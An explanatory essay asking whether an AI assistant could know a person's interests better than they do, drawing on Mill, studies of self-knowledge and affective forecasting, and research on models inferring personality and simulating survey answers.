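# Could an AI know a person's interests better than that person does?

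## What would it mean to know someone's interests better than they do?

A person's interests are what is good for them, whether or not they want it or know about it. Most people assume that adults are the best judges of their own interests, and a long tradition in liberal political thought builds on that assumption. Since the 2010s, writers on technology have promoted the rival idea that software with enough data about people could know them better than they know themselves. *Better than they know themselves?*, an article about algorithms and subjectivity, collects headlines that credit Google, Facebook, "big data" and AI with this ability. The slogan combines several claims that need different evidence, and only some of them concern what is good for a person.

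Suppose Ruth has two job offers. One pays $80,000 a year, with reasonable hours and about seven and a half hours of sleep on a work night. The other pays $140,000, but the hours are unusual and she would sleep about six. Ruth leans towards the higher-paid job. Her AI assistant, which can draw on eight years of her messages, recommends the lower-paid job as better for her. She thinks the recommendation is a mistake.

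Existing products are already close to this. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026) describes asking an assistant a routine clinical question about a rash in a child. The assistant ended its reply by asking whether the question was about a patient or one of Blashki's grandchildren. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, considers the general case of Ruth's situation, asking what follows if a system's assessment of someone's long-term flourishing contrasts starkly with that person's preferences. The paper is mainly concerned with what the system may then do. Whether the assessment is true is a separate question, and answering it does not settle who gets to choose the job.

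### Preference, interest and wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person, and serving someone's interests means raising their wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the words "good for" to identify this kind of value. Giving to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but it may or may not be good for the giver. Wellbeing also differs from happiness in the everyday sense of a contented mood, and we can assess it over a month or a whole life. Ruth might be miserable during her first winter on the unusual hours, but the career that followed might still make her life go better. Philosophers disagree about whether wellbeing consists in pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as friendship.

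A preference is only a ranking, so Ruth prefers the higher-paid job if she puts it above the other, either by choosing it or by saying so when asked. She can prefer something that is bad for her, for example because of a false belief. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which deals with how AI systems change people's preferences, cites an earlier finding by the same authors that inaccurate folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting those theories changes what they want. A person's informed preference is what they would prefer with full relevant information and sound reasoning. If Ruth wrongly believes that short nights will do her no harm, her informed preference may already match the assistant's view.

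### Four things the assistant might get right

The assistant might predict which job Ruth will take, describe her traits, forecast how satisfied she would be in each job, or identify which job is better for her. Each of these has its own criterion, the measure used to score it. The criterion for the prediction is her signature on a contract. The criterion for the description could be a personality questionnaire, and for the forecast, her own ratings of her life a year later. Nobody has an agreed measure of which job is better for her, which is a large part of why people shift from that claim to one of the others.

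Predicting a person's choices, describing her character and forecasting how she will feel are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Suppose that Ruth has changed jobs four times, each time for more money. From that record alone, an assistant could correctly predict that she will take the $140,000 job but wrongly describe her as ambitious when she is frightened of debt. Even if it correctly described her as careful, anxious about money and slow to make friends, it could not tell from those traits how she will feel after eight months of short nights. That depends on her body, her manager and much else that a list of traits leaves out.

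Economists have measured the gap between choice and satisfaction using Ruth's two jobs. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) presented the jobs to patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults and students at Cornell University. Respondents said which job they thought would make them happier or more satisfied, and which they thought they would choose. Most gave the same answer to both questions. But 12 percent of the Denver patients, 7 percent of the national sample and 23 percent of the students expected to be happier or more satisfied with the job that allowed more sleep, but said they would choose the one that paid more. Only 1 percent of each group did the reverse.

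Across all the scenarios in the study, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier 83 percent of the time. Their predictions of their own happiness were by far the best single guide to their choices, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status also helped explain them. Because the choices were hypothetical and the happiness was predicted, the survey does not show how anyone's life turned out. It does show that a fair number of people say they would choose one option while expecting another to make them happier.

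For someone like that, a correct prediction of what they will choose is a poor guide to how satisfied they will be. Even a correct prediction of their satisfaction may not settle what is in their interests. Ruth may want the salary to pay for her brother's care. If his security is part of what makes her own life go well, the assistant could be right that she would be less satisfied in the higher-paid job but wrong that the job is worse for her. Or she may be giving up some of her own wellbeing for his. Which is true depends on what wellbeing is, and more data about Ruth's moods would not decide that.

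Some AI research deliberately separates predicting what a person would prefer from judging what is best. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) asks a language model to predict which of two responses a particular user would prefer, not to give its own opinion or "the objectively best answer". Even if a model predicted Ruth's preferences perfectly, its predictions would not be evidence that she was choosing well.

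### Better at what, with what information, and when?

Even if the claim is clearly about interests, someone has to specify what "better" means. Ruth may know more about which colleagues she would enjoy, while the assistant may know more about what night work did to her five years ago. *Better than they know themselves?*, an article on algorithms and subjectivity, argues that algorithmic knowledge of people can outperform their own and still not count as better than self-understanding, because our partial and biased way of knowing ourselves is essential to being a subject at all. That argument is about self-understanding, so one could accept it and still want to know whether the assistant is right about the job.

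Any comparison between a person's judgment and an outsider's also has to specify what the outsider knows. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), a later paper by the economists behind the two-job survey, examines a real decision. They surveyed 561 American medical students shortly after the students had submitted their rankings of residencies, the hospital training posts that follow medical school. The students' own ratings of each post, on features such as prestige, location and stress, explained much of the variation in how they ranked them. Outside measures, such as characteristics of the city and a published ranking of hospitals, explained virtually none. This is a bad result for an outsider with only public data, but it does not transfer to Ruth's assistant, which has private data.

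We also have to specify whether we are comparing the assistant's knowledge with Ruth's before or after they share information. Suppose the assistant shows her old messages in which she complained that she could not think straight after night shifts, and she changes her mind. The assistant had an advantage, but lost it by sharing the messages. We also have to specify when Ruth is judging the job, because her view may be different today, after a year in it, and at seventy. The assistant's forecast could be better than one of these judgments and worse than another.

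Being better on average is easily confused with being better in a particular case. Suppose that over 100 decisions between two options, assistants pick the better option 90 times and people pick it 85 times. If people make all ten of the assistants' mistakes plus five of their own, the two disagree five times and the assistant is right every time. If their mistakes never coincide, they disagree 25 times and the person is right in ten of those cases. With the same averages, then, the assistant could be right in anywhere from 60 to 100 percent of disagreements. Ruth's case is a disagreement, so she cannot learn much from the averages alone.

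People also differ in ways that a general rule misses. In ABC News' *Higher Salary Trumps Sleep, But May Not Make You Happier* (2011), two of the economists answer their own survey question differently. Ori Heffetz would take the salary because he typically needs less than six hours of sleep, while Daniel Benjamin would take the sleep. Advice that suits most people would be bad for one of them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical paper on when to adopt an AI system's belief in place of one's own, identifies a mistake that makes this worse. Users may assume that because a system succeeds in general, it has already taken their own reasons into account. Ruth's assistant cannot have considered a reason that she never wrote down and that nothing in her messages suggests.

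### Ends and means

Part of the assistant's claim should not be controversial. Ruth's ends are the things she wants for their own sake, and her means are how she gets them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends with the example of a man who tries to jump out of a window. If he believes he will float to the ground, he is wrong about a fact, but if he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, any mistake is about values.

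Experts often know more about means than the people they advise. An accountant can tell Ruth how much of the extra $60,000 she would keep after tax. A sleep physician can tell her what irregular hours do to most people. An assistant with both kinds of knowledge would know better than Ruth in this ordinary sense, and it wouldn't need any special insight into her.

Ends are harder to know, partly because people have several that compete. An adviser has to know that Ruth cares about money and sleep, and also how much of one she would give up for the other, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. A crude idea of her priorities is enough when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect. In the residency study, this was true of 16 percent of the comparisons between posts. In the rest, the weight given to each end could matter, and students gave more weight to a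 post's prestige and its desirability for a partner when ranking posts than when predicting their own wellbeing. An adviser who learned the weights from one and applied them to the other would sometimes have recommended the wrong post. Ruth has to choose between more money and more sleep, and an error in the weights does the most damage in that kind of choice.

Some systems now try to infer people's goals as well as their habits. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a method for inferring users' underlying motivations from unstructured records of what they do. It also cautions that AI outputs are often phrased authoritatively, which masks the subjective judgments behind them. A reader can't tell from the statement "Ruth values security" whether it summarises four hundred messages or is a guess from three.

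### Mill's claim about self-knowledge

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic statement of the view that Ruth knows best. It argues that society may never compel an adult merely for that adult's own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin reconstructs the argument in his essay *Paternalism*. Restraint is an evil, so those who propose it must justify it. When conduct affects only the person concerned, the only justification left is that person's own good. But Mill holds that compulsion either fails to advance that good or does more harm than it prevents. He supports this last step with two claims about what people know of themselves and why they know it.

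Mill makes one claim about knowledge and another about motivation. He writes that the most ordinary man or woman has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's when it comes to their own feelings and circumstances. He also holds that people care more than anyone else about how their own lives go, and that the concern of others, except in close attachments, is "trifling" by comparison. Society lacks this knowledge and concern, so it has to rely on general presumptions, which it is as likely as not to misapply to the individual.

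The access claim concerns only feelings and circumstances, and a person could know both intimately and still draw the wrong conclusion about which job to take. An AI assistant's access to the two also differs. Eight years of dated messages may well be a better record of Ruth's circumstances than her memory, and an assistant that uses them is not relying on general presumptions as Mill's legislators were. But it knows about her feelings only from what she wrote and what can be inferred from it, while she experiences them directly.

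The motivation claim fares differently, because Ruth has a stake in the answer that software lacks. She will have to live with the job, which gives her a reason to get the answer right (and, perhaps, a reason to avoid an unwelcome one). Software's output depends on what its developers trained it to do. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of language models optimised for wellbeing, argues that existing approaches to alignment do not train models for people's long-term wellbeing, and that a system cannot advise people on their lives if its main aim is to please them in the next turn of the conversation. If that is right, an assistant could have all the information it needed about Ruth and still advise her poorly, because its training did not reward finding out what was good for her.

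Mill knew that the doctrine had limits. As Dworkin points out, Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* allows that people are poor judges of things meant to improve their own character, and that the presumption in their favour weakens when they decide irrevocably now what will be best for them in the distant future. Mill says the presumption is legitimate only where the judgment rests on "actual, and especially on present, personal experience". Ruth can resign, so her decision is not irrevocable. But she has never done either job, so her judgment about them is a forecast, like the assistant's.

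The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen objected that Mill had not proved that most adults know their own interests so well, and are so disposed to pursue them, that compulsion could never help. A century later the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attributed the fading sympathy for Mill's position to "a general decline in the belief that individuals know their own interest best", and thought that Mill had given the average person the psychology of a middle-aged man with fairly fixed desires. This decline does not show that the belief is false, but psychologists can measure how accurately people judge themselves.

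## How well do people know themselves and foresee what will make them happy?

Ruth can probably explain why she leans towards the higher-paid job, describe her own character, and guess how she will feel after a year of short nights. Psychologists have tested how accurately people do all three, with mixed results. Those results matter for any claim about AI because a model would have to be more accurate than the person.

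### Reasons for one's own choices

Some of the best-known evidence against self-knowledge comes from a survey about stockings. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, and most seemed to find the question bizarre.

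In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this raised the frequency of the expected answers (here, Tide) from 10 to 20 percent on average. The students could remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. In a third study, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version found his accent and mannerisms irritating, and believed that these had made them dislike him. But the accent was the same in both versions, and it irritated them because they disliked him.

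Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by guessing at a plausible cause, not by looking inward and observing the real one. They are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Salary is a plausible reason to take a job, so Ruth may well be right that the money attracts her. She is less likely to notice if the recruiter's charm also attracts her to the job.

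The failures in these studies don't show how often people are wrong in daily life. Nisbett and Wilson said they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The stockings were identical, so people also had no good reason they could give for their choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper, objects that the experiment tested knowledge of what caused a decision process, not knowledge of the process itself. Someone who is wrong about why they want something may also still be right to want it.

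Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, caught people giving reasons for their choices that could not be true. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. Including swaps they later said they had noticed, the total was no more than 26 percent. The detection rate did not depend on whether the two faces looked alike.

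People defended the face they had rejected with as much confidence, detail and emotion as they showed on normal trials. Some praised features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair after choosing a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had first picked, so some memory of the real choice survived. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people were just too polite to mention the swap. Still, a two-second judgment about a stranger's face has no consequences, and I expect Ruth would notice if somebody handed her the wrong employment contract.

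People seem to know fairly well how they weigh their options, at least when they compare them feature by feature, so the most pessimistic reading of these experiments now looks wrong. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films, that varied on nine features. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists who heard about the design had predicted lower accuracy.

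In the same project, new participants saw all of someone's choices and earned a bonus for working out how that person had made them. The choosers' own unpaid reports still accounted for more of the variation in the true weights than the observers' reports did, twice as much for homes and five times as much for films. The choosers apparently knew something about themselves that their choices did not reveal.

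This is encouraging for Ruth, because an adviser would need to learn how much weight she gives to money and sleep. But the participants had just made 100 choices between homes, which gave them fresh evidence about their priorities, and nobody gets that much practice at choosing jobs. Their accuracy also ranged from perfect to worse than chance. Their ratings of their own insight did not predict who would be accurate, so Ruth's feeling that she knows what matters to her is weak evidence that she does. And the weights behind a choice can differ from the weights that matter for a person's wellbeing, as the survey of medical students showed.

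### What friends see that the person does not

Knowing what sort of person one is takes a different kind of evidence, and friends have some of it. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire explains that self-knowledge is hard to evaluate without something to compare it with. Vazire therefore compares how accurately people judge their own personalities with how accurately their friends and relatives judge them.

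Vazire's model predicts that people judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety, because they can feel worried without showing it. It also predicts that others do better on traits that are highly desirable or undesirable, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge these calmly in themselves. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) tested both predictions on 165 people, who rated themselves and were rated by four friends and up to four strangers.

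To measure what the participants were really like, the researchers gave them an IQ test and put them in a group discussion without a leader to see who took charge, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010). Participants also had to give a two-minute speech, on camera and in front of stern experimenters, about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. People were the best judges of their own anxiety, but their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. Everyone, including strangers, was about equally good at spotting an extravert.

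In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire writes that people's ratings of themselves on traits such as intelligence were "all over the place", with some too high and some too low, and had almost no relationship to reality. Vanity therefore does not explain the result for intelligence. People close to them often rated them more highly than they rated themselves, but still gave higher ratings to those who deserved them, so even inflated ratings can help show who is more intelligent.

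Most people believe they know themselves better than others know them. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl documented how strong this belief is, then tested self-ratings and other people's ratings against daily behaviour. In a later project report, Vazire sums up this work and her 2010 study by saying that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

Ruth's decision involves both sorts of trait. She is probably the best judge of how badly debt frightens her, but her friends may know better whether she is quick enough to do the $140,000 job without working every weekend. I would not rely too heavily on the details, since one speech and one discussion are a small sample of anybody's behaviour.

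### Forecasting feelings

Ruth's preference for the higher-paid job depends partly on affective forecasting, her prediction of how she will feel in it. *Affective Forecasting*, a review chapter by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, divides such a prediction into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People are very good at predicting whether a feeling will be good or bad, and Happier Lives Institute's research review, *Affective forecasting* (2025), finds no notable errors there. Ruth can therefore trust her belief that a pay rise would please her and that exhaustion would not.

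People tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them, an error psychologists call the impact bias. College football fans, for instance, overestimate how happy or unhappy a game will leave them. One cause is that they picture the game and overlook what else will be on their minds that week. When researchers got fans to think about their other activities first, the error shrank but did not disappear. People also fail to foresee how quickly they will get used to things.

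Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that the usual experiment makes people look worse at predicting their feelings than they are. Researchers ask participants to imagine an event, such as their candidate winning an election, and to predict how happy they will be "in general" some days later. After the event, the researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the election. Someone who has just imagined a victory may take the first question to be about the victory, and so predict how happy they will be about it but later report how happy they are in general.

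To test this, Levine and colleagues surveyed students before and after the 2008 US presidential election. When the later question was about happiness in general, the students showed the usual bias: Barack Obama's supporters were less happy than they had predicted, and John McCain's supporters were less unhappy. When the question was specifically about Obama's victory, the bias disappeared among McCain's supporters, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had expected. The correlation between prediction and experience was 0.89 for the specific question and 0.30 for the general one. The higher correlation is less impressive than it looks because it pools the two groups, and a McCain supporter needs little self-knowledge to predict being less pleased about Obama's victory than an Obama supporter would be.

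A second study supported the claim about wording. At least three quarters of the students who had answered the general question said they had understood it to be about their reaction to the election. In a third study, on exam grades, students predicted milder feelings when two extra questions made the meaning clear. Those imagining a better grade than expected predicted a general happiness of 7.4 out of 9, compared with 8.4 among students who weren't asked the extra questions.

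Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. When researchers asked about feelings in general after a delay, people had overestimated how strongly they would feel by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect. The overestimate was 0.37 standard deviations when researchers asked a specific question after a delay, and practically zero when they asked a specific question immediately after the event.

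Wilson and Gilbert disputed this in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), accusing Levine's team of leaving out contrary studies, misclassifying others and miscoding some of the results. When they recalculated, the figure for specific, immediate questions rose from about zero to 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. Levine, Lench and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded studies one at a time without stating a consistent rule.

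They also ran a new experiment to test whether a very short delay matters, a point on which the two sides disagreed. One group read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the full article. Their average was 4.9 on a nine-point scale. People who read the article and answered at once averaged 4.3, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. People who watched a neutral two-minute video between reading the article and answering averaged 2.9.

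I think Levine and colleagues are right that people can often predict how they will feel about an event while they are thinking about it. But both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood later on, and that forecast matters more for Ruth's wellbeing. On an ordinary day she will seldom be thinking about her salary, though she may well be thinking about sleep. Part of the measured error comes from people misreading the questions, so she could improve her forecast by explicitly asking herself what a whole day in each job would be like.

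She could overestimate the effects of both jobs and still choose the right one. If she exaggerates the pleasure of the money and the misery of the short nights by the same proportion, the ranking of the jobs stays the same. But she may choose wrongly if she adapts to the money and the short nights at different rates. Few of these experiments can help with that, because most measure feelings at a single moment instead of tracking how they fade.

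### Asking someone who has been there

People can easily improve a forecast of how much they will enjoy something by learning how much someone else enjoyed it, but they tend not to believe this. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested the method with five-minute speed dates. Before meeting a man, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date. Some women had read a short profile of him, while others had learned only how much another woman, a stranger to them, had enjoyed her date with him. The women who had only the stranger's report made more accurate predictions than those who had read the profile.

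Another person's report also helped 88 students predict more accurately how they would react to being evaluated by a peer. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* puts the gain in accuracy from such reports at 30 to 60 percent. Yet both the participants and independent judges believed that information about the event itself would have helped more.

The speed-dating study had only 25 participants, undergraduates who may have had similar tastes. The stranger knew what the date was like but nothing about the woman making the forecast, who used the stranger's knowledge to predict her own reaction. The result therefore doesn't show that strangers knew the women better than the women knew themselves. Ruth could similarly ask someone who already works the unusual hours, though their answer would help her less if, like Ori Heffetz, they needed less than six hours of sleep.

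*Heads or Tails* (2021), by the economist Steven Levitt, reports an experiment with people who could not decide whether to make a major change, such as leaving a job or ending a relationship. They tossed a virtual coin on a website to choose between changing and staying as they were. Many ignored the result, but those whose toss favoured change were more likely to go through with it. Because the coin was random, the two groups should have been alike in other respects. Among people facing important decisions, those whose toss favoured change were happier six months later than those whose toss favoured staying as they were. Levitt therefore estimated that changing had made the people who changed because of the toss happier, and he suggested that people may be too cautious about big decisions.

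That would be a serious failure of judgment, since the participants knew a lot about their own jobs and partners, and the coin toss used none of that knowledge. But they were volunteers who found the website, were already torn and were willing to let a coin toss influence their decision, so we can learn little from the result about people who are content or have made up their minds. They also reported their own happiness, and someone who has just left a marriage has a motive to say that it was a good idea. People whose change went badly may have been less willing to fill in the follow-up survey. The finding also doesn't favour either of Ruth's offers, since both are new jobs.

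### When the person is wrong, is anyone else right?

On this evidence, Ruth is a good source on what she worries about, which features of a job she cares about and whether she would like or dislike a given change. She is a worse source on her own abilities, on influences she would never have suspected, and on how much a change will affect her ordinary mood months later. An outsider can make the same mistakes, so her weaknesses alone don't justify letting one take over those judgments.

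Nisbett and Wilson discuss a series of experiments in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders were present, but denied that the bystanders had influenced them. When the researchers who ran these experiments described them to new people, those people also predicted that bystanders would make no difference. In their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson tried to pick influences that would fool their participants, but their predictions about what would affect people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

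The outsiders who did better had something the person lacked. Friends could judge someone's intelligence without their own pride at stake, and the earlier speed dater had already met the man. The paid observers in the study of homes and films had only people's choices to go on, and they did worse than the people themselves. Ruth's assistant has no experience of night work and has never seen her in a meeting, so any advantage it has must come from her eight years of messages and what it has learned about other people.

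## Can a model describe a person better than friends do?

Eight years of messages should be plenty for a language model to describe Ruth's personality, because models can now do this from short recordings of someone talking. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models transcripts of people recording daily video diaries or saying whatever was on their minds. The models answered a personality questionnaire as each person would. Their scores agreed with people's own answers about as closely as ratings from friends and family usually do, and sometimes more closely.

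A model appears able to describe a person better than friends do. But most of this research relies on agreement with people's own answers, which is an odd measure of how well somebody else knows them.

### What Facebook likes gave away

The idea that computers know us better than our friends do became famous in 2015, when Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell published *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. Their 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The computer had only a list of what each person had "liked" on Facebook, such as articles, videos and artists.

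The researchers used a statistical method called regression to predict personality scores from likes. Using data from people whose likes and questionnaire scores are both known, regression gives each like a weight for each trait. If people who like a certain band tend to describe themselves as outgoing, that like slightly raises the predicted extraversion of anyone else who has it. A new person's predicted score for a trait is calculated by adding up the weights of all their likes. This doesn't require knowing why the band's fans are outgoing, or even whether the band has anything to do with it.

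Facebook friends and relatives described the same people on a 10-item questionnaire. On average, the computer's scores correlated at 0.56 with people's own scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings. The computer improved with more likes. According to Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (2015), it needed 10 likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 likes, enough for the computer to beat a family member but not a spouse.

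The computer's lead over friends was small, and both were often wrong. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other can account for. With a correlation of 0.56, the computer accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in people's own scores. Friends, with a correlation of 0.49, accounted for about 24 percent. If the scores follow a bell curve and we pick two volunteers at random, the computer would correctly identify which one has the higher score on a trait about 69 percent of the time, and a friend would do so about 66 percent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time.

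Some of that lead may come from the study's design. Ten questions measure a personality less precisely than a hundred, which would have lowered the friends' correlation however well they knew the person. The researchers also asked the friends to describe the person, whereas they trained the regression to predict the person's own questionnaire answers. The study didn't test whether the friends or the computer could judge what would be good for the person.

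### When the person's own answers are the answer key

A bigger problem is that a person's own questionnaire counts as the right answers, so the person gets a perfect score by definition. A model can come closer to those answers than a friend does, but it can't do better than the person who gave them. The 0.56 figure is therefore evidence about how computers compare with friends, and it can't show that a computer knows people better than they know themselves.

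Scoring descriptions against people's self-ratings is least reliable for traits that people judge badly in themselves. In Vazire's experiments, friends judged participants' intelligence and creativity better than the participants did. Suppose Ruth describes herself as careless, although her colleagues rely on her to catch their mistakes. A model that had read her many messages calling herself an idiot might predict that she would tick "careless", and it would score higher than a friend who correctly called her careful. Training on thousands of questionnaires teaches a model how people describe themselves, including the mistakes they commonly make.

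Researchers can score the computer, the friends and the person against something other than the person's self-description. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell checked how well the personality scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's scores predicted these outcomes better than the friends' ratings did, and predicted some of them better than people's own questionnaire scores did.

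Here the computer did better than the person's questionnaire score, but that score captures much less than the person knows. Ruth knows whether she smokes, even though her score for conscientiousness may be a poor guide to it. Likes can also reveal an outcome directly. Someone who likes a politician's page has more or less announced their politics, so a computer could predict their political attitudes without learning anything about their character. A friend filling in ten items about personality could not pass on that kind of information.

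Ruth may also have traits that leave no trace online. The researchers conceded that humans might be better at judging traits "without digital footprints" and traits that depend on subtle thinking. Someone ashamed of her debts may never mention them in a message, though her sister could know about them.

### Models that read what people say

Language models have better material than a list of likes, and they can often use it without special training. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) lists earlier attempts to infer personality from Facebook posts, which reached correlations of about 0.3 with people's own scores. In its own experiment, a model interviewed people and could ask more when an answer was unclear. The model's scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire at between 0.38 and 0.58, depending on the trait.

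Participants in that experiment rated the model's description and the questionnaire's as equally accurate, at about four out of five. Yet the two methods gave significantly different scores for agreeableness and extraversion. People apparently recognise themselves in descriptions that don't match each other, so Ruth shouldn't put much trust in an assistant just because its account of her feels right.

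Wright and colleagues had just over 160 participants and got the best agreement by averaging the scores of several models. The scores also helped predict people's daily behaviour and mental health. But the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* explains that the researchers compared the models' results with the levels of agreement found in other studies, and did not test the models directly against the participants' own friends and relatives. They also do not yet know whether AI could predict people's relationships, health or career success better than self-reports do, which would matter more to Ruth than a match with her questionnaire.

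*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* found a similar result for mental health problems. Models' ratings from only a few minutes of audio had an average correlation of 0.42 with people's own reports of their symptoms. Across earlier studies, the average for people who knew the patient, such as relatives and clinicians, was between 0.43 and 0.45. On this evidence, the models did about as well as these people, but no better. The models could also follow changes from one day to the next.

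Other recent results are less consistent. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 people, including firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, students and people who had recently been through an injury or trauma. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model, to score each transcript, its scores correlated only weakly and inconsistently with participants' own. They then trained another small model, GPT-4.1 mini, on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest. In its best run, the correlation was 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. The results for extraversion changed noticeably when the researchers repeated the training, and most methods predicted openness poorly.

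Even the higher figures may overstate how well the trained model judges individuals. The interview questions differed between the groups, and firefighters may describe their own conscientiousness differently from patients or students. A model that recognised someone as a firefighter could then guess better without having learned much about that person.

The same doubt applies to any model that seems accurate on average. If most people score near the middle of a five-point scale, a model that gives everyone a three will seldom be far off. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) tested whether models' personality scores reflected the individual or just a typical person. The scores often stayed close to the population average, or to the model's default answers, even when the model was given text the person had written. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some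 traits. An assistant could therefore have a low average error while capturing almost nothing that distinguishes one person from another, and its errors would be largest for unusual people.

### Simulating a person from an interview

A personality score leaves out much about a person, so some researchers have tried to predict a person's answers to a wide range of questions. They build a model, often called a digital twin, that uses one person's data to answer as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) built one for each of 1,052 American adults. A 2026 revision of the study used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than the first version used.

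Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, starting with a request for the participant's life story, and asked an average of 82 follow-up questions of its own. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family. They also completed a Big Five personality questionnaire and played games for small sums of money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

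To simulate a participant, the researchers gave the language model the interview transcript and up to four survey questions at a time, and told it to answer as that person would. In some versions the model also had the participant's other survey answers, but never the answer it had to predict. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that nearly repeated something from the interview, which left 150.

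People don't always give the same answer twice, so in the original version of the study, the researchers divided each simulation's accuracy by the participant's consistency with their own earlier answers. Suppose a simulation of Ruth matches 68 of her first 100 answers, and Ruth herself matches 80 of them when she retakes the survey. The simulation's normalised score is 0.68 divided by 0.80, or 0.85, even though it got 32 of the 100 answers wrong.

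The original study became known for a score of 85 percent, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this figure was normalised. Simulations given only demographic information scored about 70 percent. In the revised version, Park and colleagues put the raw accuracy in the main text, alongside the participants' consistency. The right-hand column below shows each raw figure divided by the average consistency of 79.5 percent.

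| How the survey answers were predicted | Answers matched | As a share of retest consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation using demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation using the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation using the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

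Anyone could get a normalised score of 75 percent without knowing anything about Ruth by giving the most popular answer to every question. The interview and survey answers raised raw accuracy by about 13 percentage points over that baseline, a substantial gain that covers about two thirds of the gap between the baseline and the participants' own consistency.

Retesting also offers a way around the criterion problem, because people no longer get a perfect score automatically. If Ruth says yes to a question nine times out of ten, her answers on two different days will match 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 90 percent of the time, so it would predict her next answer better than her last answer does.

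People's own answers still predict what they will say two weeks later, on topics such as religion or the police, better than the simulations do. When Park and colleagues tested the simulations, the best version matched 70.7 percent of the answers participants gave two weeks later, while the participants' own first answers matched 79.5 percent.

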